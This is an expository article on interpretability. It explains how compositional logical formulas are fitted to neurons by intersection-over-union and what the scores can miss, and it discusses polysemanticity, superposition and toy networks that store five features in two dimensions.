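# Superposition, polysemantic neurons and the limits of compositional explanations

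## How a neuron is explained, and how superposition differs from polysemanticity

A compositional explanation is a short logical formula over human concepts, such as "(table OR chair) AND dining room", that describes when one neuron of an artificial neural network is active. To find it, researchers run the network on a large set of images in which tables, chairs, dining rooms and other concepts are labelled, and look for the formula whose labelled areas best match the areas where the neuron responds. The method is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs. Most work on the method concerns networks that recognise images.

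Many neurons respond to several things with no obvious connection. A formula of two or three concepts may cover only part of what makes such a neuron respond, and two quite different formulas may fit it about equally well. How much a formula leaves out depends on how researchers record the neuron's activity, which concepts they have labels for, how long they allow the formula to be, and how they search for it.

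### From activations to a score

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer contains many channels, and a channel applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image. In this field "neuron" (or "unit") usually means one such channel. Its output for one image is a grid of numbers, the activation map, with high numbers wherever the channel responds strongly. In late layers the grid is coarse. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) studies the image classifier InceptionV1, where one of the last layers takes in 832 maps of only 7 by 7 numbers each.

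Human labels are much finer than a neuron's activation map, since annotators outline a table pixel by pixel. Researchers therefore enlarge the map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which gives each new point a weighted average of the nearest original values. They then turn the enlarged map into a yes-or-no mask by counting the neuron as firing wherever the value reaches a threshold. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) sets the threshold separately for each neuron, so that only 0.5 per cent of its activations over the whole dataset exceed it. This figure is still common, and it means that an explanation covers only a neuron's strongest responses. More generally, researchers can choose any interval of values to count as "firing" in a given analysis, and this interval is called an activation range.

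The labelled images are called the probing dataset, and they can differ from the network's training data. Each concept has a mask of the same kind as the neuron's. The mask for "table" is on at every location (one pixel in one image) labelled "table". Bau and colleagues built a probing dataset, Broden, by merging five existing collections, and tested neurons against 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels cover the whole image, so the mask for "dining room" is on at every pixel of a photograph of a dining room.

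The score that compares the two masks is intersection over union, or IoU. If $N$ is the set of locations where the neuron fires and $M$ the set where the concept holds, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|N \cap M|}{|N \cup M|}.$$

The denominator is the number of locations where the neuron fires plus the number of "extras", locations where the concept holds but the neuron does not fire. A concept's score rises as it covers more of the locations where the neuron fires, and falls as it adds extras. An IoU of 1 means the masks are identical, and 0 means they don't overlap. The numerator and denominator are both counted over the whole dataset, so a concept that fits the neuron well in three images and badly in three hundred gets a low score.

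*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) gives a toy case with six locations and three concepts, here labelled A, B and C.

| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | IoU with the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Concept A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Concept B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
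| Concept C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 = 0.40 |

Concept B and the neuron are both on at locations 1 and 2, and at least one of them is on at locations 1 to 4, so B scores 2/4. Concepts that match different parts of the neuron's firing can get the same score. A and C both score 0.40, but A matches the firing at locations 1 and 2, while C matches it at locations 1 and 3.

### One concept per neuron

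The later methods build on Network Dissection, which computes a neuron's IoU with every concept in Broden and labels the neuron with the highest-scoring concept. Bau and colleagues counted a neuron as a detector for its concept if the IoU exceeded 0.04. They used the count to compare networks, and reported that other cut-offs changed the number of detectors but not the networks' ranking.

A concept that scores 0.04 describes a single neuron only very loosely. The same score could mean that the concept covers 4 per cent of the locations where the neuron fires and nothing else, or that it covers all of them but is 25 times as large as the area where the neuron fires.

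Bau and colleagues also checked the labels against human judgement. Paid raters saw 15 images for each neuron, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of them. The test network was AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise scenes. Among the neurons that people had found interpretable, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer, against 91 per cent of human-written labels. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. Much of that larger gap arose because Broden's colour and texture labels could match good human descriptions for only a minority of first-layer neurons. A neuron that responds cleanly to something Broden has no label for gets a poor score, as does a neuron with no clear meaning, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

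The restriction to one label matters more for neurons with several meanings. Bau and colleagues noted that one neuron can pass the cut-off for multiple concepts, but they kept only the top one. In their examples from GoogLeNet, another image classifier, one unit responds to horses and dogs, and another to white ellipsoids and jets. "Four-legged animal" might cover the horses and dogs, but no ordinary word covers both the ellipsoids and the jets, so a single label has to omit one of them.

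### Formulas as operations on masks

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced the single concept with a logical formula and searched for the formula with the highest IoU. A formula has a mask just as a concept does, and three operations build it from the concept masks, location by location:

- A OR B is on wherever at least one of the two is on.
- A AND B is on only where both are on.
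- A AND NOT B is on where A is on and B is off.

A scene label covers the whole image, so "table AND dining room" picks out the table pixels in photographs of dining rooms. "Table AND white" picks out the white parts of tables. OR widens a mask, while the other two operations can only narrow it.

The six-location example shows how combining concepts can improve the score. A AND B holds only at locations 1 and 2, which excludes every location where A or B holds but the neuron doesn't fire. It misses location 3 but scores 2/3, or 0.67, better than any single concept. A OR C covers all three firing locations but also includes locations 5 and 6, so it scores 3/5. With three concepts, the best formula is (C AND NOT A) OR B, which covers all the firing locations and one extra, for a score of 3/4. Building this formula one concept at a time means first going from C to C AND NOT A, which lowers the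 score to 1/3.

These operations limit formulas in two ways. First, a formula cannot cover a location where none of its concepts is labelled, even if the neuron fires there. Second, formulas with different wording can have the same mask. In La Rosa and Gilpin's example, "cat AND NOT dog" has the same mask as "cat" if no pixel is labelled as both cat and dog. The two formulas then have the same IoU for every neuron, but a reader could take the longer one to mean that dogs suppress the response.

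### Neurons with several meanings

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers usually notice this when the images that activate a neuron most fall into distinct groups. Black and colleagues show a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds most strongly to images of dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps boats. Language models have such neurons too. One in GPT2-Medium responds to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

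*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses a stricter definition. The neuron must activate strongly for two distinct concepts, and intervening on those activations must change the network's behaviour in ways connected with both. IoU is relevant only to the first requirement, because it measures how much the neuron's firing coincides with the labels. A high score is not evidence that later layers use the neuron to represent those concepts.

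"Unrelated" is also a judgement by the person looking at the images. Barez and colleagues point out that a network may use concepts that people have no words for. Dog noses and metal poles might share some property of shape or shine that the network detects but no dataset labels. The neuron would then have one meaning, and would appear to have several only because the vocabulary has no label for it. A formula joining the two labels with OR would fit such a neuron and a truly polysemantic one equally well.

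### Superposition as a possible cause

Researchers observe polysemanticity in neurons, and superposition is a hypothesis about why it occurs. A layer's activations at one position form a list of numbers, one per neuron. This list is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. A feature, meaning a property of the input that the network itself represents, may correspond to a direction in that space, that is, a fixed pattern of activity across the neurons. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that are not all at right angles to one another. Because there are more features than neurons, at least some neurons must take part in representing several features, so superposition produces polysemantic neurons.

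The overlap doesn't necessarily ruin the computation. Black and colleagues imagine one neuron that responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another that responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later neuron for cars can have a threshold that it reaches only when both are active, so car wheels activate it but a cat ear or a dumbbell alone does not.

Barez and colleagues describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact, and say that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves show that superposition is the cause. They cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who found that polysemanticity can arise even when there are no more features than neurons. At least three other arrangements could produce polysemanticity.

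**Features at an angle to the neurons.** Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, with strengths $p$ and $q$, and that activations may be negative. The network could store them as

$$n_1 = \frac{p+q}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad n_2 = \frac{p-q}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Both neurons respond to both features, but the two feature directions are at right angles, so $(n_1+n_2)/\sqrt{2}$ recovers $p$ exactly and $(n_1-n_2)/\sqrt{2}$ recovers $q$. A rotation of the space would give one neuron per feature, which is impossible under superposition because there are fewer dimensions than features.

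An experiment on AlexNet gives some evidence of how far trained networks are from this arrangement. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons of its last convolutional layer. The rotated layer holds the same information, and a compensating rotation before the next layer leaves the network's output unchanged. Yet the number of distinct concepts that matched a single unit fell by 80 per cent, so the original neurons were much better aligned with human concepts than arbitrary directions are. One likely reason is that activation functions act on each neuron separately, so training favours features that line up with neurons. Some features in the layer may still lie at an angle to the neurons. The experiment also shows that a rotation alone, with no additional features, can make single units much harder to label.

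**Features that are not directions.** The network may represent a property using more than the direction of the activations. Black and colleagues scaled up the activations that a picture of a cougar produced in one layer of InceptionV1, which changed their size but not their direction. In a purely linear network, the predicted class would stay the same, but InceptionV1's prediction changed to cheetah. This is a mild confusion between similar animals, and the experiment did not test whether any particular neuron is polysemantic. But it shows that size can affect what later layers compute, so a neuron's activity may mean different things when it is weak and when it is strong. If so, comparing the number of directions with the number of neurons would miss part of what the layer represents.

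A network could in principle compute without reusable features, by storing answers to individual inputs in its weights like a lookup table. Mathematicians use such constructions to prove how much a network of a given size can store. Each neuron would fire for whatever inputs the storage scheme assigned to it, so it would look polysemantic even though there were no underlying features to count. The known constructions tend to need unrealistically precise weights, so training is unlikely to produce them in that form. It could conceivably produce something closer to them when a network has to memorise large amounts of patternless data.

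A compositional explanation cannot distinguish between these causes, because each can make a neuron fire in several unrelated groups of locations, and the formula is fitted only to those locations. An explanation such as "flower OR ball pit" is therefore at most evidence that the neuron is polysemantic.

Writers often use these terms less carefully. Some treat them as synonyms, or speak of superposition whenever one neuron encodes several relationships between concepts, regardless of how many features the layer represents. The literature on compositional explanations makes this confusion easy. La Rosa and Gilpin, for example, cite the 2022 study of superposition in toy networks by Elhage and colleagues when they speak of polysemantic behaviour. Below, "superposition" means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, and "polysemantic" describes a neuron that fires for several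 separate combinations.

### What the best score can leave out

If a neuron fires for several combinations of concepts, the formula with the highest IoU may not report them all. Suppose a neuron fires at 100 locations, of which 60 are white parts of tables and 40 are flowers. Those 60 are all the white table locations in the dataset, but there are 100 other flower locations where the neuron doesn't fire. The formula "white AND table" matches 60 of the 100 firing locations and nothing else, so its IoU is 60/100, or 0.60. Adding "OR flower" matches the other 40 firing locations but also the 100 flower locations where the neuron is inactive, which lowers the IoU to 100/200, or 0.50. A search for the highest IoU would therefore choose the first formula over the second, even though flowers account for 40 per cent of the neuron's firing.

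## Formulas for the neurons of a scene classifier

Mu and Andreas first tested the method from *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* on a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier trained to recognise scenes, such as corridors, alleys and swimming holes, on a large collection of photographs, Places365. They explained all 512 neurons of its last convolutional layer, the last stage before the network chooses a scene. Their labels, which cover 1,105 concepts, came from ADE20k, a set of annotated scene photographs included in Broden. They kept Network Dissection's threshold of 0.5 per cent, so the two methods are identical when formulas have only one concept, and the single-concept scores serve as a baseline.

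### Building a formula one concept at a time

With 1,105 concepts and three operations, there are about 12 billion ways to write a formula of three different concepts, too many to compare one by one with each neuron. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which extends only the best partial formulas:

1. Score every single concept by IoU and keep the ten best.
2. Join each of the ten to every concept in the list with AND, OR and AND NOT. This gives about 33,000 new formulas.
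3. Score these, keep the ten best and extend them in the same way.
4. Stop at the maximum length and return the formula with the highest score.

The maximum is only a ceiling. For one neuron, with a limit of ten concepts, the search returned a formula of six.

Each step of the search adds one concept to the whole formula built so far, which produces formulas such as ((A AND B) OR C) AND NOT D. The search cannot build "A AND B" and "C AND D" separately and then join them with OR.

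Beam search can also miss a good formula because the formula's first part scores badly. In the six-location example above, the best formula was (C AND NOT A) OR B, with an IoU of 0.75. A search with a beam of two would keep A AND B (0.67) and A OR C (0.60) at the second step and discard C AND NOT A (0.33). Adding a third concept to either remaining formula can't raise its score above 0.67, so the search would end with that score. A beam of ten makes this rarer, but La Rosa and Gilpin later found that 10 to 40 per cent of beam-search explanations fall short of the best score when concepts overlap.

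### What longer formulas add

A little algebra shows which concepts can enter a formula. Suppose the current formula has an IoU of $I/U$, where $I$ is the number of matched firing locations and $U$ the size of the union. Adding a concept with OR brings in $i$ more firing locations and $e$ more extras. Only the extras enlarge the union, so the score rises exactly when

$$\frac{I+i}{U+e} > \frac{I}{U}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \frac{i}{e} > \frac{I}{U}.$$

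Adding a concept with OR raises the score only if, among the locations it adds, the ratio of those where the neuron fires to those where it doesn't is higher than the current score. With AND NOT, which removes locations, the score rises if that ratio among the removed locations is lower than the current score.

At an IoU of 0.06, which is typical of this network, a concept improves the formula if it adds more than 6 locations where the neuron fires for every 100 where it does not. That is still over ten times the rate expected by chance, since the neuron fires at only 0.5 per cent of all locations. So the concepts in these formulas are related to the neuron's firing, but the neuron may not fire in more than nine tenths of the area that one of them adds.

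The mean IoU in the scene classifier was 0.059 with one concept and 0.099 with up to ten, an increase of 68 per cent. Allowing more than ten concepts added little. Much of the improvement comes from the first few concepts. Mu and Andreas list the first 40 neurons, unselected, in their supplement, and the average score for these neurons rises from about 0.055 with one concept to 0.080 with three. For unit 0, the formula "reception OR work surface OR bar" scores 0.106, and adding seven more concepts raises the score to 0.107.

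Some of the rise in IoU with formula length is built in, because a search with a higher length limit can still chothe shorter formula. Mu and Andreas did not report scores on images held back from the search, which would show how much of the gain carries over to new photographs. An IoU of 0.099 is also low in absolute terms. If the formula's mask and the neuron's mask were the same size, only 18 per cent of each would overlap the other. Mu and Andreas suggest noisy activations, neuron errors and concepts missing from Broden as possible reasons for the remaining mismatch.

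Unit 106 is their main example of what can be learned from the extra concepts. Its best single label, "bullring", has an IoU of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for three concepts and 0.17 for ten. The ten-concept formula joins bullring, pitch, volleyball court, batter's box, baseball stadium, baseball field, tennis court and badminton court with OR, then adds "AND NOT football field" and "AND NOT railing". They conclude that the neuron detects sports fields in general, except football fields.

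The first half of that conclusion is convincing because eight kinds of playing area are unlikely to end up in one formula by accident. The exception for football fields is less convincing. "AND NOT football field" can only remove locations that an earlier concept already covers, such as the pitch in a photograph labelled as a football field. By the inequality above, removing them improves the formula's score as long as the neuron fires at fewer than about 17 of them for every 100 where it is silent. So the neuron could respond to football fields far more often than to the average location and still get this formula.

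The same study applied the method to a language model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The "locations" were 10,000 pairs of sentences, and the concepts recorded which words and parts of speech occurred in each sentence and how much their words overlapped. For the language model, scores were still rising past a formula length of 30. One possible reason is that, unlike in the scene classifier, any activation above zero counted as firing, so the formulas had to cover weak responses as well as strong ones.

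That choice also makes the scores hard to compare. Unit 473 of the language model has an IoU of 0.586, far higher than any neuron listed for the scene classifier. Its formula requires a noun in the first sentence and excludes a few words, such as "sleeping" and "nobody", from the second. Mu and Andreas label its meaning "unclear". Nearly every English sentence about a photograph contains a noun, so the formula is true for most of the dataset and will closely match any neuron that fires that often.

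### Judging 128 neurons by hand

Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 neurons and their ten-concept formulas to find out whether the neurons had learned coherent concepts or fired for unrelated ones. They judged 88 neurons (69 per cent) to be meaningful and 40 (31 per cent) polysemantic. The meaningful neurons fell into three groups.

| Judgement | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful: the concepts are related in sense | 50 | various kinds of tower |
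| Meaningful: the concepts look alike but are unrelated in sense | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape, read as "vertical rails" |
| Meaningful: a narrower version of a labelled concept | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| Polysemantic | 40 | bookcase OR fire station OR book |

The polysemantic share depends heavily on how the second row is classified. The words "cradle", "autobus" and "fire escape" have no obvious connection, but Mu and Andreas saw vertical rails in all the images and noted that Broden has no label for them. A reader who was not persuaded by the rails would count the neuron as polysemantic. If all 28 neurons in that row were reclassified this way, the polysemantic share would rise from 31 to 53 per cent. It could also be lower than 31 per cent, because some of the 40 neurons counted as polysemantic might respond to a shared property that nobody noticed.

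They report no independent raters or measure of agreement between judges. Bau and colleagues had at least asked paid raters whether a label fitted. Deciding whether a neuron has one meaning is harder, because somebody has to think of the common property first, and people are good at finding such properties in small sets of pictures.

The supplement lists these judgements for each of the first 40 neurons. Of these, 15 have concepts related in meaning, 12 have concepts that only look alike, and 13 are polysemantic. Here are some of their formulas, each with up to three concepts.

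| Unit | Formula | IoU | Reading by Mu and Andreas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | cockpit OR wave OR viaduct | 0.054 | one meaning: dome-like things |
| 39 | pool table OR pillow OR swimming pool | 0.048 | one meaning: flat surfaces |
| 32 | fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring | 0.058 | one meaning: red things |
| 12 | (dining room AND table) OR fire escape | 0.072 | polysemantic |
| 18 | badlands OR needleleaf forest OR slot machine | 0.072 | polysemantic |
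| 34 | child's room OR dorm room OR youth hostel | 0.032 | polysemantic: beds and shelves |

Nobody would reach these judgements from the formulas alone. "Cockpit OR wave OR viaduct" looks at least as miscellaneous as the formula for unit 18, but the researchers judged only unit 18 to be polysemantic. The formula for unit 34 looks coherent because it lists three sorts of bedroom, but they found that the neuron responds to both beds and shelves.

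IoU scores don't distinguish neurons whose concepts only look alike from polysemantic ones either. With formulas of up to three concepts, the 12 neurons in the first group average an IoU of 0.067, and the 13 polysemantic neurons average 0.068. An OR list covers the same locations whether or not its members share an unlabelled property, so there is no reason to expect a difference.

Such lists can also arise when the vocabulary has a suitable label, as unit 32 shows. Its best single concept is "red", with an IoU of 0.045. When three concepts are allowed, the search instead returns a fire station, a bullring and a boxing ring, which together score 0.058. The label "red" covers every red object in the dataset, including many that don't activate the neuron, while the three scenes cover fewer areas where it is inactive. The higher-scoring formula is therefore arguably the worse description. Someone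 who saw only that formula could easily take unit 32 for a polysemantic neuron.

### Testing a formula by changing the picture

Mu and Andreas also checked whether the formulas predict what the network does. Each neuron in the layer has a connection weight to every scene class, so they could find the neurons that contributed most to a class. They then edited pictures based on those neurons' formulas. The neuron for water that is not blue contributes to the class "swimming hole". When they turned the water in a picture of a swimming hole blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", and other networks trained on Places365 also misclassified the edited picture. Another neuron supports the class "clean room" and also fires for ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network classified it as a clean room, but the other networks did not.

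These experiments go beyond overlap because they connect a concept in the formula with a change in the output, which is close to the second requirement that Barez and colleagues set for polysemanticity. But they can't show how many meanings a neuron has. Pasting a cradle into a street scene could change the prediction to "fire escape", though this worked less reliably than the igloo example and depended on the cradle's size and position. The result could come from a neuron that responds to vertical rails, which a cradle has, or from one that responds separately to cradles and fire escapes.

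A more decisive experiment would use objects the formula doesn't mention. If the neuron detects vertical rails, it should fire for a prison door or a picket fence and stop firing for a cradle with solid sides. Mu and Andreas report no test of this kind. They also warn that the explanations don't prove causation, and that the network may represent a concept even if it is missing from a formula. For example, a concept spread over several neurons may not show up clearly in any of them.

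A close match to a formula also doesn't show that a neuron helps the network. In the scene classifier, predictions tended to be more accurate when neurons with higher IoU were firing (a correlation of 0.31), but in the language model they tended to be less accurate (−0.60). Many of the language model's neurons that match simple formulas well respond to crude cues, such as the word "nobody" in the second sentence, which the model associates with contradiction.

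### Specialised neurons or arbitrary choices

When each neuron in the scene classifier is labelled with one concept, many neurons get the same label. "Pool table" is the best label for 15 of them, "house" for 12 and "corridor" for 11. Only 42 per cent of the labels belong to a single neuron. Of the formulas of length 3, 97 per cent belong to a single neuron, and at length 10 all of them do. Mu and Andreas take this as evidence of significant specialisation. In their view, the 15 "pool table" neurons do different things, and the longer formulas show the differences.

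That may be right, but the figures would look much the same if it were wrong. At length 1, each of the 512 neurons gets one of 1,105 labels, so repeats are likely. At length 3, there are billions of possible formulas, and two neurons get the same one only if all three concepts and both operations match. Even two slightly noisy copies of one neuron could get different formulas, because when candidates have almost equal scores, a few pixels can change which one scores highest.

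Some of the "unique" formulas are also very similar. Three neurons have "sink OR toilet OR bathtub", and two others have "sink OR toilet OR countertop". These count as two different formulas, though all five neurons evidently respond to something about washing areas. Unit 3 has "auditorium OR indoor movie theater OR indoor theater proscenium", and unit 17 has "auditorium OR conference center OR indoor movie theater". Two of the three concepts are the same, though Mu and Andreas interpret unit 3 as a detector of screens and unit 17 as a detector of flat areas. The images may justify that distinction.

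One way to tell the two explanations apart is to run the search twice, on separate halves of the images. If neurons are specialised in the way the formulas suggest, each should get much the same formula both times. Another way is to count how many other formulas score within, say, 0.001 of the best one. Mu and Andreas report neither test. The nearest thing to one came five years later, in research intended to supply the labels that Broden lacks.

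### Masks from a segmentation model

If a neuron detects a concept that a human-annotated dataset doesn't label, adding the label means outlining every instance of the concept in thousands of photographs. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) use an open-vocabulary segmentation model to do this instead. The model is a network that takes an image and a list of words and marks where each word applies, even if the word wasn't in its training data.

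The user first writes a list of concepts, or several lists at different levels of detail, such as whole birds, parts of birds and colours. For each list, the segmentation model assigns every pixel to the most likely concept on it. These assignments replace the human masks, and the search proceeds as before. La Rosa and Gilpin used CAT-Seg as the segmentation model, with a maximum formula length of three and a beam size of five. They divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and explained each range separately, so their scores are not directly comparable with those for the top 0.5 per cent of activations.

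Because this design gives each pixel only one concept from each list, two concepts on the same list never overlap. Joining them with AND always gives an empty mask, and joining them with AND NOT changes nothing, as in the earlier "cat AND NOT dog" example. Within a single list, only OR can improve a score, and its results are ambiguous. AND and AND NOT become useful only when the user supplies several lists.

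To see whether the automatic masks were good enough, La Rosa and Gilpin tested them in the setting of the original study, using 512 neurons of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and photographs from ADE20k. They had the segmentation model use the dataset's own list of labels. The mean IoU in the highest activation range was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with the human ones. In the lowest range, the model's masks gave 0.212 and the human ones 0.219. Four other segmentation models did about as well in the highest range, with means from 0.064 to 0.082. All these differences are small compared with the spread between neurons.

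The formulas agree much less than the average scores, which hardly changed. The two sets of explanations share 86 per cent of their concepts in the lowest range but only 56 per cent in the highest, even though the neurons, photographs and vocabulary were the same and only the source of the masks changed. Because the masks differ, a different formula may be correct for each set, so this comparison isn't the stability check described above. It does show that the neuron alone doesn't determine the particular words in its formula.

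La Rosa and Gilpin trace the disagreements to several sources:

- **Different names for one thing.** One neuron gets "CD player" with human masks and "video player" with the model's. Both labels probably refer to the same sort of box.
- **Wrong labels.** The segmentation model often marks vertical tanks as arcade machines. Such errors are easy to spot by looking at the images.
- **No suitable concept.** For some neurons the two methods choose different concepts and different images, and the images share a visual pattern that has no name on the list. Each method then settles on whichever labelled objects happen to show the pattern.

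La Rosa and Gilpin address the third source, the vertical-rails problem, by letting the user revise the list of concepts. One neuron, explained as "trade name" with an IoU of 0.093, seemed to respond to shops or shop windows, which had no label in their ADE20k vocabulary. They added the missing concepts and had the model redraw the masks. The new concepts entered the explanation and the IoU rose. They point out that the user changes only the vocabulary, so the search will leave out any suggestion that fits the neuron badly.

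This only partly protects against bad guesses. The user proposes a concept after seeing where the neuron fires, and the search then scores it on the same dataset. With enough attempts, some phrase is likely to fit a neuron's strongest images better than the original labels did, whether or not it describes what the network detects. Scoring the new concept on fresh photographs would be a fairer test.

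The method is most useful where no human masks exist. La Rosa and Gilpin also explained 2,048 neurons of a network that identifies bird species. To use human masks, they had to show this network the furniture and street scenes of ADE20k. Some neurons got explanations such as "pool table", in one case with an IoU of 0.328, which is very high for this field, although the object has nothing to do with the network's task. When they instead used photographs of birds and a list of bird species, colours and body parts, the mean IoU in the highest range was 0.077, compared with 0.052 for the human masks.

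A study with 100 participants supports the same conclusion. They rated, from 1 (none) to 5 (all), how many concepts in an explanation appeared in the regions where a neuron fired, had the right level of detail and were relevant to the task. For the bird network, explanations from open-vocabulary masks averaged 4.30 for relevance, and those from ADE20k's human-annotated masks averaged 1.51. For the scene classifier, both averaged 3.53 on whether the concepts appeared, and explanations from open-vocabulary masks scored slightly higher on the other two questions. A concept counted as appearing if it was visible in at least some of the regions. The ratings therefore measure whether the named concepts belong in the explanation, but an explanation that leaves out half of a neuron's behaviour could still score 5 on every question.

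In principle, a user could now type "vertical rails" and see whether it scores higher than "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" and replaces it. A higher score on new images would be good evidence that the neuron has a single meaning. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the neuron might be polysemantic, the user might have chosen the wrong words, or the segmentation model might be unable to find rails. The last is a real possibility, since La Rosa and Gilpin say that current segmentation models do not yet handle visual patterns well enough.

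## A toy network that stores five features in two dimensions

Nobody knows in advance which features an image classifier represents, so researchers can check a neuron's formula only against more images. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by choosing the features themselves. They trained very small networks on artificial data, then examined the weights to see how each network stored each feature.

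### Compressing and restoring a list of features

The input to such a network is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Each number is 0 with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a smaller number $m$ of hidden values, $h$, and then tries to restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

ReLU is a common activation function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Column $i$ of the matrix $W$, written $W_i$, is the direction that represents feature $i$ among the hidden values. To estimate a feature, the network measures how far $h$ points along that feature's direction and adds a constant, the bias $b_i$. Training minimises the squared errors, each weighted by the importance $I_i$ of its feature:

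$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2.$$

If two directions are not at right angles, activity in one feature changes the estimate of the other. The size of this interference is the dot product $W_i \cdot W_j$. Without the final ReLU, interference of either sign adds to the loss, and storing more than $m$ features is never worthwhile, so the network keeps only the $m$ most important features, one per dimension.

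With the ReLU, some interference causes no error. For example, a network can store two features in a single hidden value, $h = x_1 - x_2$, and estimate them as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. When only $x_1$ is active, $-h$ is negative, so the ReLU correctly sets the estimate of $x_2$ to zero. This fails only when both features are active, because they then cancel. Elhage and colleagues call two features stored in opposite directions an antipodal pair.

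That failure is rarer when features are sparser. Let $p = 1-S$ be the share of inputs on which each feature is active, and suppose both features are equally important and there is no bias. A network that drops $x_2$ makes an error whenever $x_2$ is active, so its average loss is $p/3$. The antipodal pair makes an error only when both features are active, so its average loss is $p^2/3$. If each feature is active on 5 per cent of inputs, the antipodal pair has one twentieth of the loss of the network that drops $x_2$.

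The same reasoning applies to larger groups. If five features are each active half the time, 81 per cent of inputs contain at least two active features, but the figure falls to just over 2 per cent if each is active 5 per cent of the time. The training loss on such sparse data depends mostly on how well the network handles one feature at a time. When only one feature is active, negative interference causes no error, and a slightly negative bias can cancel small positive interference.

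### From dedicated dimensions to a pentagon

Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of differing importance and two hidden values. When all the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the other three. At a sparsity of 80 per cent, it stored four features as two antipodal pairs and dropped the least important. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

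If the features are equally important and each is active on 5 per cent of inputs, the best arrangement is a regular pentagon with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. Each feature interferes positively with its two neighbours (0.309, the cosine of 72 degrees) and negatively with the two features further away (−0.809). One can also work out what fraction of a dimension each feature occupies, by dividing its squared length by the sum of all five features' squared projections onto its direction:

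$$\frac{1}{1 + 2(0.309)^2 + 2(0.809)^2} = \frac{2}{5}.$$

Five features at two fifths of a dimension each use up the two dimensions exactly.

The changes between arrangements are abrupt. In a smaller experiment with two features and one hidden value, Elhage and colleagues varied how sparse the features were and how important the second one was. The network stored only the first feature, both features or only the second, with sharp boundaries between the three outcomes. The pentagon also changes abruptly. Once one of its features becomes about two and a half times rarer than the others, the best arrangement switches to two antipodal pairs, and the network drops the rare feature.

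Training does not reliably find the best arrangement, so "Toy Models of Superposition" reports the lowest-loss result from several fits of each network. The paper also suggests that the neat geometry may be at least partly specific to the toy network. The pentagon is therefore a useful, fully worked example, but weak evidence about how a large network arranges its features.

### When a hidden value counts as a neuron

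If we call the two hidden values of the pentagon network "neurons", there is no fixed answer to what each one responds to. For any rotation $O$, $(OW)^{\top}(OW) = W^{\top}W$, so rotating the whole pentagon leaves every output unchanged but changes which features contribute to the first hidden value.

Applying an activation function to each hidden value separately removes this freedom, because a rotation would then change the outputs. Elhage and colleagues call a coordinate a "neuron" only if the architecture singles it out in a way like this. To study neurons, they added a ReLU to the hidden layer, so that $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$, and trained networks with ten features and five neurons. They trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity and examined the best.

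| Share of inputs on which a feature is active | What the five neurons store |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Five features, one per neuron |
| 20 to 50% | Three features with a neuron each, and three more on the other two neurons |
| 15% | Two features with a neuron each, and five more on the other three neurons |
| 12% | One feature with its own neuron, and six more on the other four neurons |
| 5 to 8% | Eight features, with every neuron polysemantic |
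| 4% or less | Ten features, each on a pair of neurons |

The same small network can contain both neurons with one meaning and polysemantic neurons, which have several. The proportion of polysemantic neurons grows as features become rarer.

The last row shows a limit of compositional explanations. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so if each feature has its own pair, every neuron helps represent four features. The formula "A OR B OR C OR D" would describe such a neuron correctly. But the network recognises A when this neuron and one other fire together, and no formula for a single neuron can express that, because an AND in a compositional explanation joins concepts rather than neurons.

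Elhage and colleagues point out a weakness in this version of the toy network, which is that the hidden ReLU does nothing useful for the task and training works around it wherever possible. They therefore set a task that needs the ReLU, computing the absolute value of each of 100 features with 40 neurons. When features were active on 30 per cent of inputs, every neuron represented a single feature. At 0.1 per cent, all the neurons were highly polysemantic. In between, many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its main feature, so an explanation based on the top 0.5 per cent of activations would probably miss the others.

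### A formula for one coordinate of the pentagon

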